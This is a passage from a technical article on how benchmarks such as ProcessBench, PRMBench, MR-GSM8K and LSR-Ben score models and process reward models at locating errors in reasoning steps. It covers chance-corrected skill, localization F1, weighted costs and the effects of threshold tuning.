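The averages don't show how much the models differed. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97.2% of flawed solutions, more than any other model, but it passed only 7.8% of clean ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.525, barely better than guessing. Claude Fable 5 flagged fewer flawed solutions, 72.6%, but passed 96.1% of clean ones and had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.844.

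Providing the correct answer improved error detection more than error location. A model can compare the two final answers and conclude that the solution is wrong without checking any of the working. A program that only makes this comparison would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on these solutions, higher than the models' average, but would locate no errors. It would also miss all 24 solutions that have flawed working but a right answer. The language models didn't detect more of those 24 with the answer than without it, although the group is too small to rule out a modest change in either direction.

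### Why flags come late

Giving the models the reference answer also increased the share of late flags from 20.9% to 34.7%. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the models may work backwards from the wrong conclusion, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

A model can also flag an error late when it reads forwards, because an early mistake may look reasonable until a later step makes its consequences obvious. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that a checker that stops at the first suspicious step will often stop too late for this reason. Their method checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and supports the next one. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each in turn, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

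On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the checker, the method located 76.8% of errors, compared with 71.0% for a forward-only method, but correct accuracy fell from 97.4% to 90.7%. The method's advantage was clearer on long chains of arithmetic with inserted errors. With Llama 3.3 70B as the checker, the two methods were about equal on the shortest problems, but on the longest the new method scored 56.5% and the forward-only method 46.6%. This fits the explanation, since a longer chain can have more steps between a mistake and its visible effects.

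If late flags come from missing information, hiding the later steps should make the first error harder to locate. Yeadon and colleagues hid them by showing their eight models one step at a time, as most PRMs read a solution. Exact flags fell from 26.1% to 19.6%, and missed errors rose from 38.3% to 42.2%. However, the models also had to make a separate decision at every step, so the fall isn't due only to hiding the later steps. More decisions also mean more chances of a false alarm, and DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of clean solutions in this test.

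### Tolerance windows and chance

Some evaluators count a flag as correct if it is close enough to the labelled step. *StepFinder* (2026) reports accuracy on failed runs by groups of agents, using windows of one to five steps on either side of the labelled step. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), the proposed method's accuracy on one dataset rises steadily as the window widens.

Some of this rise is automatic, because a wider window is easier to hit by luck. If a five-step solution has its error in the middle, a random flag is exact 20% of the time and within one step 60% of the time. To correct for this, Yeadon and colleagues calculated how often each model would succeed if it flagged the same solutions but chose the step at random. Their skill score is

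$$\text{skill} = \frac{L - L_{\text{chance}}}{1 - L_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $L$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the model's flag counts as correct. A score of 0 means no better than random placement, and 1 means perfect. The table gives the averages without the reference answer. The chance rates follow from the skill scores and gains that the paper reports.

| | Exact step | Within one step |
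|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.261 | 0.372 |
| Chance rate | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| Skill | 0.199 | 0.201 |

Allowing a one-step window raises the observed rate by 0.111 but the chance rate by 0.136. Skill hardly changes, so the higher score isn't evidence that the models were nearly right.

Correcting for chance also shrinks the gap between detection and location. Balanced accuracy is 0.637 and exact location is 0.261, but guessing already gives 0.5 on the first measure. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, balanced accuracy becomes 0.27, compared with 0.20 for location. The two corrections aren't identical, because the one for location holds fixed which solutions the model flags, but much of the original gap still comes from the different chance levels.

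Random placement can be too easy to beat when errors tend to occur in the same part of each solution. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore also tests rules that always choose the first, middle or last step without reading anything. It picks the best rule on half of the runs and scores that rule on the other half, repeating this over many random splits. A method gets credit only if it beats the best rule. The calculation needs only the labels and the length of each run, so evaluators could apply it to ProcessBench, where many errors come within the first few steps.

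### When exact match is too strict

Exact match is too strict when two neighbouring steps are both reasonable answers, which was common in the physics study. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs named the same step 43.4% of the time and were within one step of each other 64.3% of the time. There is little reason to expect a model to match a label more reliably than experts match each other.

On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed, the eight models located 38.2% of errors, compared with 26.1% overall. Disputed labels probably explain part of the difference, but undisputed errors are also likely to be easier to find. The models still failed to locate most of the errors in these solutions, so exact matching can't be the only reason for their low scores.

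The choice of score also depends on how the flag will be used. If a person will check the flagged part of a solution, a flag one step away from the error is nearly as useful as an exact one. A reviewer willing to check several separate steps may care more about whether the true error is among the top few candidates, which *StepFinder* also measures. If a language model will rewrite the solution from the flagged step onward, a flag one step early makes it redo one correct step, but a flag one step late leaves the error in place. A window for this use should therefore accept early flags but not late ones.

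In a system of several agents, a developer may only need to know which agent to fix. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore reports agent accuracy alongside accuracy on the exact step. For agent accuracy, a prediction that names the wrong step still counts as correct if the right agent produced that step. This measure also needs a correction for chance, because a random guess will often be right in a system of two agents.

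## Combining the two accuracies into one F1

A model that flags more steps usually locates more errors but also raises more false alarms, so error accuracy and correct accuracy tend to pull against each other. To rank models by one number, ProcessBench and LSR-Ben combine the two into the localization F1. With $e$ for error accuracy and $c$ for correct accuracy,

$$F = \frac{2ec}{e+c}$$

$F$ is the harmonic mean of $e$ and $c$. When the two are equal, $F$ has the same value; otherwise it is closer to the smaller one. Zheng and colleagues chose it to balance criticizing too much against failing to find errors.

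### How it differs from the usual F1

Papers on first-error tests mostly call this number "the F1 score", but that name usually refers to the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a model that flags solutions, recall is the share of flawed solutions it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that fall on flawed solutions. Error accuracy is similar to recall but also requires the model to pick the right step. In place of precision, the localization F1 uses the share of clean solutions that the model passes.

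The difference matters because precision depends on how many flawed solutions the test set contains. In this invented example, a model flags 80% of flawed solutions, always at the right step, and passes 80% of clean ones.

| | 500 flawed, 500 clean | 100 flawed, 900 clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Clean solutions flagged | 100 | 180 |
| Precision | 80.0% | 30.8% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 80.0% |
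| Usual F1 | 80.0 | 44.4 |
| Localization F1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The model behaves identically in both columns, so the localization F1 stays the same and only the usual F1 changes. This stability is useful on ProcessBench, where flawed solutions make up 52% of the GSM8K part and 76% of the Omni-MATH part. A program that marks every solution correct would be right on 48% of the GSM8K solutions and 24% of the Omni-MATH ones, but its localization F1 would be 0 on both.

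Because of the same property, the localization F1 is still 80 in the right-hand column, where 69% of the model's flags are false alarms. A teacher who wants to know how far to trust a flag needs the precision, calculated for the mix of solutions that students hand in.

Changing the mix of flawed and clean solutions leaves $F$ unchanged only if each kind stays as hard to judge as before. The mix also affects the margin of error. Omni-MATH has only 241 clean solutions, so GPT-4o's 65.6% accuracy on them has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

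The usual F1 is also a ratio of counts. It equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. The localization F1 can't be interpreted as a ratio of counts in this way, so a value of 50 doesn't mean that the model handles half of any set of solutions correctly.

### When one accuracy is very low

$F$ is always less than twice the smaller accuracy, however high the other one is. Two critics from 2024 show this. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every clean solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, so its $F$ is 26.8, while the ordinary average would be 57.8. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 32.4% of the errors but passed only 1.5% of the clean solutions (5 out of 339), so its $F$ is 2.8.

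$F$ is more sensitive to changes in the lower of the two accuracies. A one-point rise in $e$ changes $F$ by about $(c/e)^2$ times as much as a one-point rise in $c$. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which has an error accuracy of 19.5% and a correct accuracy of 97.3% on OlympiadBench, this ratio is about 25. One more point of error accuracy would add about 1.4 to its $F$, while one more point of correct accuracy would add less than 0.1. A developer who tunes such a model for $F$ therefore has much more reason to raise its error accuracy than to protect its correct accuracy.

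Opposite faults can produce the same $F$. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, tested PRMs on planning puzzles, including a type called Rooms that they excluded from their own training data. On Rooms, Skywork-PRM-7B located 14.7% of the errors and passed no clean solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K located no errors and passed all the clean solutions. Both have an $F$ of 0, although the first would give a user many false alarms and the second would never report an error.

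Ordinary scores can also hide differences between models. On LSR-Ben, with extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 averages 50.1 and Kimi-K2-Instruct 49.1. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 flagged a step too early in 41.7% of flawed solutions and flagged too late or not at all in 18.1%. For Kimi, the figures were 22.4% and 35.8%. Both models have an error accuracy of 40% to 42%, so even $e$ and $c$ together would not reveal this difference.

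An $F$ of 0 is also not the level of chance. Suppose a program passes a solution with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of its $n$ steps at random. Then $e = (1-q)/n$ and $c = q$. The best choice of $q$ and the resulting score are

$$q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{n}}, \qquad F = \frac{2}{(1+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

On nine-step solutions, about the average length on OlympiadBench, this program passes a quarter and scores 12.5. On five-step solutions, about the average length on GSM8K, it scores 19.1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 2.8 is therefore well below blind guessing, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's 26.8 is less than 8 points above it.

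### A case where the mean decides the winner

The table compares three ways of averaging $e$ and $c$ on OlympiadBench. The arithmetic mean is $(e+c)/2$, and the geometric mean is $\sqrt{ec}$. The first two rows are critics from 2024, included to show how the formulas behave and not as a guide to current models.

| | Error accuracy (%) | Correct accuracy (%) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Localization F1 |
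|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 58.4 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 19.5 | 97.3 | 58.4 | 43.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 35.7 | 87.3 | 61.5 | 55.8 | 50.7 |
| The same base model, retrained by Pisano and Navigli | 51.7 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |

GPT-4o beats Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct by 18.9 points on localization F1 and loses by 6.3 points on the arithmetic mean.

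One argument for the arithmetic mean is that it equals the share of solutions a model would get exactly right if half of them were flawed. On such a set, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct would get more right than GPT-4o. The arithmetic mean is also the formula for balanced accuracy, which Yeadon and colleagues used for detecting errors in physics solutions.

The arithmetic mean works less well for locating errors. In a detection test, a program that flags everything and a program that flags nothing both score 50, so 50 is a natural baseline. In a localization test, passing everything still scores 50, but flagging the first step of every solution scores only half the percentage of erroneous solutions whose first error is in that step. GPT-4o's arithmetic mean is 52.1, just 2.1 points above that of a program that passes every solution without reading it. The best reason to prefer the harmonic mean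 here is that it gives that program a 0.

The geometric mean is a compromise between the localization F1 and the arithmetic mean. Like the F1, it falls to 0 when either accuracy does, but an imbalance lowers it less. It ranks the first two rows of the table in the same order as the F1, and the last two in the same order as the arithmetic mean.

The last two rows compare two models trained from the same base model. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K on human step labels to classify each step as right or wrong. Pisano and Navigli instead used regression to predict a graded score, and added planning puzzles to the training data. On OlympiadBench, their model's error accuracy was 16 points higher and its correct accuracy 34 points lower. Its $F$ was 1.7 points higher, but with 661 flawed and 339 clean solutions, each $F$ is uncertain by 3 to 4 points, so this is effectively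 a tie. The arithmetic mean fell by 9 points, which is too much to attribute to sampling.

Pisano and Navigli also compare regression and classification when neither uses the planning data, and conclude that regression is better. Regression raises the localization F1, averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, from 56.5 to 60.6. However, it lowers the arithmetic mean of the two accuracies from 65.7 to 61.8, because correct accuracy drops from 89.7% to 69.3%. Their conclusion therefore depends on the choice of mean. Moving the threshold can trade one accuracy for the other in much the same way, without retraining.

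### PRMBench's score over step labels

PRMBench, the benchmark of inserted mistakes, has a label for every step, so its score can use more than the first error. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, define it as

$$\text{PRM-Score} = w_1 \cdot F1_{\text{neg}} + w_2 \cdot F1$$

Both parts are the usual F1 of precision and recall, calculated over individual steps. $F1$ measures how well the model picks out the correct steps, and $F1_{\text{neg}}$ measures how well it picks out the wrong ones. Song and colleagues say they designed the weights to separate models as much as possible. Equal weights of 0.5 reproduce their results. For example, GPT-4o's $F1$ of 86.9 and $F1_{\text{neg}}$ of 46.7 average to its PRM-Score of 66.8.

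With equal weights, this is the macro F1, the plain average of the F1 for each class. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) had already used macro F1 for this kind of test, but reported one figure for whether a solution contains an error and another for which steps are wrong, so there was no need to choose weights.

Because the PRM-Score uses precision, it depends on the proportion of steps that are wrong. A PRMBench solution has an average of 13.4 steps, and 2.1 of them (about 16%) are wrong. A program that marks every step as correct would have an $F1$ of about 91 and an $F1_{\text{neg}}$ of 0, so its PRM-Score would be about 46. A coin flip on every step would score about 43.

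Song and colleagues list 50.0 for random guessing, which seems too high and makes some models look worse than they are. The table shows two of these models. Its last column, which isn't part of PRMBench, gives the harmonic mean of the two step accuracies.

| | Accuracy on correct steps (%) | Accuracy on wrong steps (%) | PRM-Score | Harmonic mean of the accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0 | 13.0 | 54.2 | 22.9 |
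| MathShepherd-Mistral-7B | 51.5 | 61.1 | 47.0 | 55.9 |
| Coin flip | 50.0 | 50.0 | about 43 | 50.0 |

MathShepherd is more accurate than a coin flip on both correct and wrong steps, but its PRM-Score of 47.0 is below the listed random score. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B misses 87% of the wrong steps but scores 7 points higher than MathShepherd, because most steps are correct and it accepts nearly all of them. So a model that accepts almost every step can have a respectable PRM-Score and a very low localization F1.

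Two models can also rank in a different order on PRMBench and ProcessBench for reasons unrelated to the formula. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that PathFinder-PRM-7B has a higher PRM-Score on PRMBench than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 67.7 against 65.5, but a lower ProcessBench average, 69.5 against 73.5. PRMBench also counts redundant and circular steps as wrong. PathFinder leads by 6.8 points on those steps and by 1.4 points on tests of missing conditions, disguised errors and alternative solutions, but trails by 0.2 points on plain factual and logical errors. Most of its advantage on PRMBench therefore comes from steps that may contain no mathematical mistake and that ProcessBench annotators might have accepted.

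### MR-Score

The score in MR-GSM8K has three parts, because the benchmark asks a model to judge a solution, name the first wrong step, and explain the error. Zeng and colleagues measure the first part with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). One way to write it is

$$\text{MCC} = (c + d - 1)\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{correct}}\,N_{\text{incorrect}}}{N_{\text{accepted}}\,N_{\text{rejected}}}}$$

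Here $c$ is the correct accuracy and $d$ is the share of incorrect solutions that the model rejects. Under the root are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in the test set, and the numbers that the model accepts and rejects. The MCC runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing. The full score is

$$\text{MR-Score} = w_1\max(0, \text{MCC}) + w_2\,\text{ACC}_{\text{step}} + w_3\,\text{ACC}_{\text{reason}}$$

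$\text{ACC}_{\text{step}}$ is the share of incorrect solutions in which the model names the first wrong step, so it is the error accuracy $e$. $\text{ACC}_{\text{reason}}$ is the share in which it also explains the error correctly. Zeng and colleagues chose the weights by experiment to spread the models out. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce their results. GPT-4-Turbo's three parts, for example, are 63.3, 48.8 and 46.3, which give

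$$0.2 \times 63.3 + 0.3 \times 48.8 + 0.5 \times 46.3 \approx 50.5$$

A model earns credit for an explanation only if it has named the right step, so 80% of the score depends on locating errors. Accuracy on correct solutions affects the score only through the MCC, which has a weight of 20%. A model can therefore reject most correct solutions and still score fairly well.

Phi-3 and Qwen1.5-72B, the two models whose judging and locating scores disagreed, show how much this matters. Without worked examples in the prompt, they have these scores:

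| | Error accuracy (%) | Correct accuracy (%) | MR-Score | Localization F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 32.9 | 11.3 | 22.9 | 16.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 19.1 | 83.7 | 20.9 | 31.1 |

Phi-3 scores slightly higher than Qwen1.5-72B on the MR-Score, but Qwen1.5-72B scores far higher on the localization F1, calculated here from the published accuracies. The localization F1 ranking is more sensible for most purposes, because a checker that rejects nearly nine out of ten correct solutions is of little use.

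The MR-Score also doesn't suit most PRMs, which output numbers and can't explain an error. When Pisano and Navigli tested PRMs on MR-Ben, which also requires explanations, they dropped the explanations and used the localization F1. The MCC is still useful without the rest of the MR-Score. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about images and text, reports it next to an F1 for a task in which a PRM judges candidate next steps.

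### Averaging over subsets

ProcessBench's headline number is the plain average of four localization F1s, one for each source of problems. The GSM8K part has 400 solutions and each of the others has 1,000, so one GSM8K solution counts as much as two and a half from elsewhere. This can change the order of two models:

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Plain average | Average weighted by number of solutions |
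|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 54.4 |

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct leads on the plain average only because of the easiest problems. Zheng and colleagues chose the number of solutions in each part when they built the benchmark, so weighting by those numbers isn't inherently more correct. A user with mostly competition problems should look at the last three parts and ignore GSM8K.

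Averaging the F1s across subsets can give a different score from averaging the accuracies first. Suppose a model has an $e$ of 90% and a $c$ of 10% on one subset, and the reverse on another. Its $F$ is 18 on each subset, and so is the average, but averaging the accuracies first gives 50% for both and an $F$ of 50. Calculating $F$ within each subset, as ProcessBench does, shows that the model is unbalanced on both. For many real models the difference is small; GPT-4o's two scores are 61.9 and 62.0.

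The average across subsets, though, is an arithmetic mean, so a very low score on one subset lowers it only a little. On LSR-Ben, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averages 37.4 over nine subjects, including 49.4 on analogical reasoning and 8.5 on abductive reasoning (inferring the cause of an observation). If its score on abductive reasoning fell to 0, its average would drop by less than one point.

### When one mistake costs more

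The localization F1 gives $e$ and $c$ equal weight, but for many users one kind of mistake is worse than the other. When someone filters training data, a false alarm removes one usable solution, while a missed error may lead a model trained on that data to reason wrongly. In a tutoring program, a false alarm means telling a student that correct work is wrong.

One adjustment is to give error accuracy a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

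$$F_w = \frac{1}{\dfrac{w}{e} + \dfrac{1-w}{c}}$$

With $w = 0.5$, this is the localization F1. The weight has fairly little influence. In the OlympiadBench comparison, GPT-4o beats Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct on $F_w$ for any $w$ above 0.19, but on a weighted arithmetic mean it wins only if the weight on $e$ is above 0.60. If a user worries more about false alarms and gives error accuracy a weight of 0.3, $F_w$ still favors GPT-4o, while the arithmetic mean favors Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct.

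If the user can estimate the costs, it is better to calculate them directly. Let $\pi$ be the share of solutions that are flawed, and let failing to locate an error cost $k$ times as much as a false alarm on a clean solution. Then the average cost per solution, with a false alarm costing 1, is

$$\text{cost} = \pi k(1-e) + (1-\pi)(1-c)$$

This formula brings back the share of flawed solutions, which the localization F1 leaves out. Using the OlympiadBench accuracies, GPT-4o is the cheaper choice when $k$ is above these values:

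| Share of solutions that are flawed | GPT-4o is cheaper if $k$ is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 13.3 |

GPT-4o's localization F1 is 18.9 points higher, but if only one solution in ten is flawed, a user would prefer it only if they considered a missed error more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm. This assumes that the accuracies on OlympiadBench carry over to the user's own solutions, which the user could check on a small labelled sample.

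It also assumes that flagging the wrong step of a flawed solution is as bad as flagging nothing. If any flag leads a person to reread the whole solution, or a filter to discard it, it is better to replace $e$ with the share of flawed solutions that the model flags at any step.

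## Setting the threshold for step scores

A developer can change a PRM's localization F1 a great deal by moving the threshold, without changing the PRM. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM in the pencil example passed the clean solution but located neither error. Other thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Clean solution | Wrong-answer solution | Flawed right-answer solution | Localization F1 |
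|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | no flag, correct | flags step 3, too late | no flag, misses the error | 0 |
| 0.65 | no flag, correct | flags step 2, correct | no flag, misses the error | 66.7 |
| 0.80 | no flag, correct | flags step 2, correct | flags step 1, correct | 100 |
| 0.95 | flags step 3, false alarm | flags step 2, correct | flags step 1, correct | 0 |

Three invented solutions exaggerate the effect. With real PRMs the differences are smaller, but they can still be large when solutions are long.

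### Why the threshold matters more in long solutions

Suppose a PRM flags each correct step with probability $a$, and flags the first wrong step with probability $d$ if it has flagged nothing earlier. Assume the outcomes at different steps are independent. Raising the threshold raises both $a$ and $d$.

To pass a clean solution of $n$ steps, the PRM has to avoid a false alarm $n$ times. To locate an error that follows $k$ sound steps, it has to avoid a false alarm $k$ times and then flag the wrong step. The correct accuracy $c$ and error accuracy $e$ are therefore

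$$c = (1-a)^n, \qquad e = (1-a)^k\, d$$

The table compares two hypothetical thresholds on short and long solutions. The higher threshold catches more errors ($d = 0.7$) but flags 5% of sound steps, while the lower one catches fewer ($d = 0.5$) and flags 1%. The last column gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Threshold | Correct accuracy | Error accuracy | Localization F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
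| 8 steps, error after 3 | higher | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 8 steps, error after 3 | lower | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 25 steps, error after 10 | higher | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 25 steps, error after 10 | lower | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The choice of threshold barely affects the score on the short solutions, but on the long ones the lower threshold gives a score 24 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100.

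Most of that gap comes from correct accuracy, but the higher threshold also locates fewer errors in the long solutions, even though it is better at recognizing a wrong step. The PRM gives only one answer per solution, so a false alarm on an earlier step makes it miss the error. With these numbers, the higher threshold has better error accuracy only when eight or fewer sound steps come before the error.

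Long solutions also require a very low false-alarm rate per step. To pass 90% of clean solutions, a PRM can flag about 2.1% of sound steps if the solutions have five steps, but only 0.5% if they have 21. Five is about the average for GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, and 21 is the average for deductive-reasoning solutions in LSR-Ben.

### Where the independence assumption fails

False alarms tend to cluster. A PRM that gives low scores to an unusual notation may flag several steps of the same solution, but the first false flag is enough to make its verdict on that solution wrong. Suppose a PRM flags no sound steps in half of all solutions and 10% of sound steps in the other half. The average is 5%, as in the table, but its correct accuracy on 25-step solutions would be 0.54, almost twice the 0.28 that the formula gives. The formula therefore tends to overstate how much correct accuracy falls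 as solutions get longer.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the problem. Zheng and colleagues use the same threshold for GSM8K and OlympiadBench, and Skywork-PRM-7B passes 82.9% of clean solutions on the first and 31.9% on the second. These solutions average 5.1 and 8.7 steps, respectively. If only the length differed, the formula would predict a fall to about 73%. Most of the drop must have another cause, probably that the PRM is worse at recognizing sound steps in Olympiad problems.

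In ProcessBench, many first errors come early, in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH and in the second to sixth on the two Olympiad-level sets. When the first error is early, few steps before it can raise a false alarm, however long the solution is. Length should therefore reduce accuracy more on correct solutions than on solutions with errors.

An evaluator can measure the two parts of error accuracy directly, without assuming independence. In LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues count how often a model flags a step before the first error, and how often it accepts all the earlier steps but then fails to flag the wrong one. These counts give the share of flawed solutions with no early flag, and the share of those in which the PRM then flags the error:

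| | No flag before the error | Error flagged, if no earlier flag | Error accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 83.4% | 32% | 26.7% |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 65.6% | 37% | 24.4% |

The PRMs have similar error accuracies but fail in different ways. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fails, it mostly misses the error, so a higher threshold might help it. Universal-PRM-7B already flags a step too early in about a third of the flawed solutions, so a higher threshold could easily make it worse.

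### Rules for choosing a threshold

The simplest threshold is 0.5. It needs no labelled data, and it suits a PRM whose score is a well-calibrated probability that the step is correct. Even then, 0.5 may not give the best localization F1, because the best threshold depends on solution length and on how often the PRM has to avoid a false alarm.

With Monte Carlo labels, a score of 0.5 means about half of the sampled continuations should succeed. A correct step in a very hard problem may score lower than that, and a wrong step in an easy problem may score higher because the model that writes the continuations often recovers from the error. The same threshold therefore means different things on easy and hard problems.

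An absolute threshold has no clear meaning for some reward models. Nikulkov trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a loss that depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which score separates right from wrong. A cutoff on the change in raw score from one step to the next avoids this problem because the added constant cancels out.

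ProcessBench uses a tuned threshold for the two Skywork PRMs, which output scores and not verdicts. Zheng and colleagues chose the value with the highest F1 on the GSM8K part and used it on all four parts. They also report what happens when each part has its own best threshold. For Skywork-PRM-7B the results are:

| | Error accuracy, GSM8K threshold | Error accuracy, own threshold | Correct accuracy, GSM8K threshold | Correct accuracy, own threshold | F1, GSM8K threshold | F1, own threshold |
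|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.8 | 44.1 | 69.2 | 70.9 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.9 | 18.9 | 31.9 | 48.1 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 14.0 | 14.4 | 41.9 | 58.1 | 21.0 | 23.1 |

The threshold from GSM8K was too high for the harder problems. Lowering it raised correct accuracy by 16 points on each Olympiad-level set, and error accuracy rose slightly. The length formula predicts this when early false alarms are common.

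Still, the threshold explains little of Skywork-PRM-7B's weakness on OlympiadBench. Even at its best threshold, the model scores 27.1, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K scores 50.7 without threshold tuning.

Other researchers tune on MATH. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the same method to set a training temperature instead of a step threshold. The temperature controls how much of the blame for a wrong answer falls on the lowest-rated steps. The paper tries 20 values and keeps the one with the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. It could not use a split of its training data for this, because that data has labels only for final answers.

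In the same paper, higher temperatures lower the F1 on GSM8K and raise it on the two Olympiad-level sets, so a developer who tuned on GSM8K would tend to pick a different temperature from one who tuned on OlympiadBench.

For LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues set aside 20 clean and 20 flawed solutions in each of the nine subjects as a development set. They choose the threshold with the best F1 on those 40 solutions, which they exclude from the test. Five of the 13 PRMs need a threshold, and the others already output a verdict for each step.

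This rule keeps the tuning data separate and adapts the threshold to the subject. Its weakness is the small sample. If a PRM locates the error in five of the 20 flawed solutions, its score of 25% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The chosen threshold may therefore be far from the best one. At the benchmark's rates of pay, labelling 40 solutions costs about 240 dollars, so a developer with a new subject could afford a larger set.

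For a benchmark with several subsets, such as VisualProcessBench (a test of reasoning about images), the evaluator can also choose the single threshold that gives the best F1 over the whole benchmark, rather than fitting one to each subset. But if the evaluator chooses it using the test solutions themselves, the score is the best the PRM could achieve with a single threshold, and a user who must set the threshold in advance will usually get a lower score.

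### When tuning inflates a score

When an evaluator tries several thresholds on a test set, the one that scores best does so partly by luck. If the evaluator then reports that threshold's score on the same solutions, luck inflates the score.

Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and sampling error moves each one's F1 on MATH by about 2 points in either direction. If these errors were independent, the highest-scoring setting would look about 3.7 points better than it is. That would raise an average over four subsets by a little under 1 point. The real inflation is usually smaller because all the settings are tested on the same solutions, so their errors are largely shared.

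*The Weakest Link Tells It All* includes MATH, the subset used for tuning, in its reported average. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the paper's method averages 40.2 and the best competing method 38.1. On the three subsets not used for tuning, the lead shrinks from 2.1 points to about 1.0. With a smaller Llama model, the lead over the next-best method is 6.7 points with MATH and about 6.2 without it, so that advantage doesn't come from the tuning.

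Thresholds need particular care when an evaluator tunes one model's threshold and leaves the others at their defaults. In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a PRM using only final answers, labelling every step right if the answer is right and wrong if it isn't. Many of these labels are false, so the PRM splits its probability among "right", "wrong" and a "buffer" for uncertain steps. The step score is the probability of "right" alone.

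Sun, Liu and colleagues then vary the threshold on that score. As the threshold rises, correct accuracy falls gradually, while error accuracy and localization F1 rise at first and then drop sharply. F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.9. A value so far above 0.5 is plausible because the buffer takes some of the probability that a two-option PRM would assign to "right" or "wrong".

The sharp drop also fits the length formula. If most sound steps score just above 0.9, a slightly higher threshold flags many of them, so the first flag often falls on a sound step before the true error. In one example from the paper, two sound steps score 0.97 and 0.99 and the first wrong step scores 0.11. Any threshold between 0.11 and 0.97 locates this error, but a threshold of 0.98 would flag the first step instead.

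FreePRM's average F1 on ProcessBench is 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a PRM trained on the same data with automatic step labels. Some of this 24.1-point gap, which the paper presents as evidence for the training method, may come from the threshold. On Omni-MATH, the comparison PRM passes 95.0% of error-free solutions but locates only 4.0% of errors. It flags very little, so a higher threshold would probably raise its F1. The paper mentions no separate tuning set for FreePRM's threshold.

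The comparison with Skywork-PRM-7B is stronger evidence. That PRM averages 42.1 in ProcessBench, and tuning a separate threshold for each subset raises the average to about 43.9, still 9 points below FreePRM.

A fairer comparison tunes every model in the same way. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) compares two ways of using a reward model to find questions that a language model can't reliably solve. One applies tuned thresholds to the step scores, and the other applies a single tuned cutoff of 0.9 to the solution score. Recall is nearly equal, at 0.92 and 0.90, so the precision figures can be compared directly. Precision is 0.70 with step scores and 0.54 with the solution score.

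### Good step ranking, mostly false flags

Even a well-chosen threshold can produce mostly false alarms if wrong steps are rare. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) tested PRMs on engineering problems, such as finding the volume of a chemical reactor. Five language models each solved 60 problems, and three experts labelled every step of the 300 solutions. The researchers then ran three open PRMs, counting a step as wrong if it scored below 0.5.

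The best PRM had an AUROC of 0.825 on steps, meaning that a randomly chosen sound step outscored a randomly chosen wrong step about 82.5% of the time. Yet in solutions with right answers, three out of four steps it flagged as wrong were sound.

Precision falls when errors are rare, for steps as for whole solutions, and this can explain the contrast. If $\pi$ is the share of steps that are wrong, and $a$ and $d$ now apply to all sound and all wrong steps, the precision of a flag is

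$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

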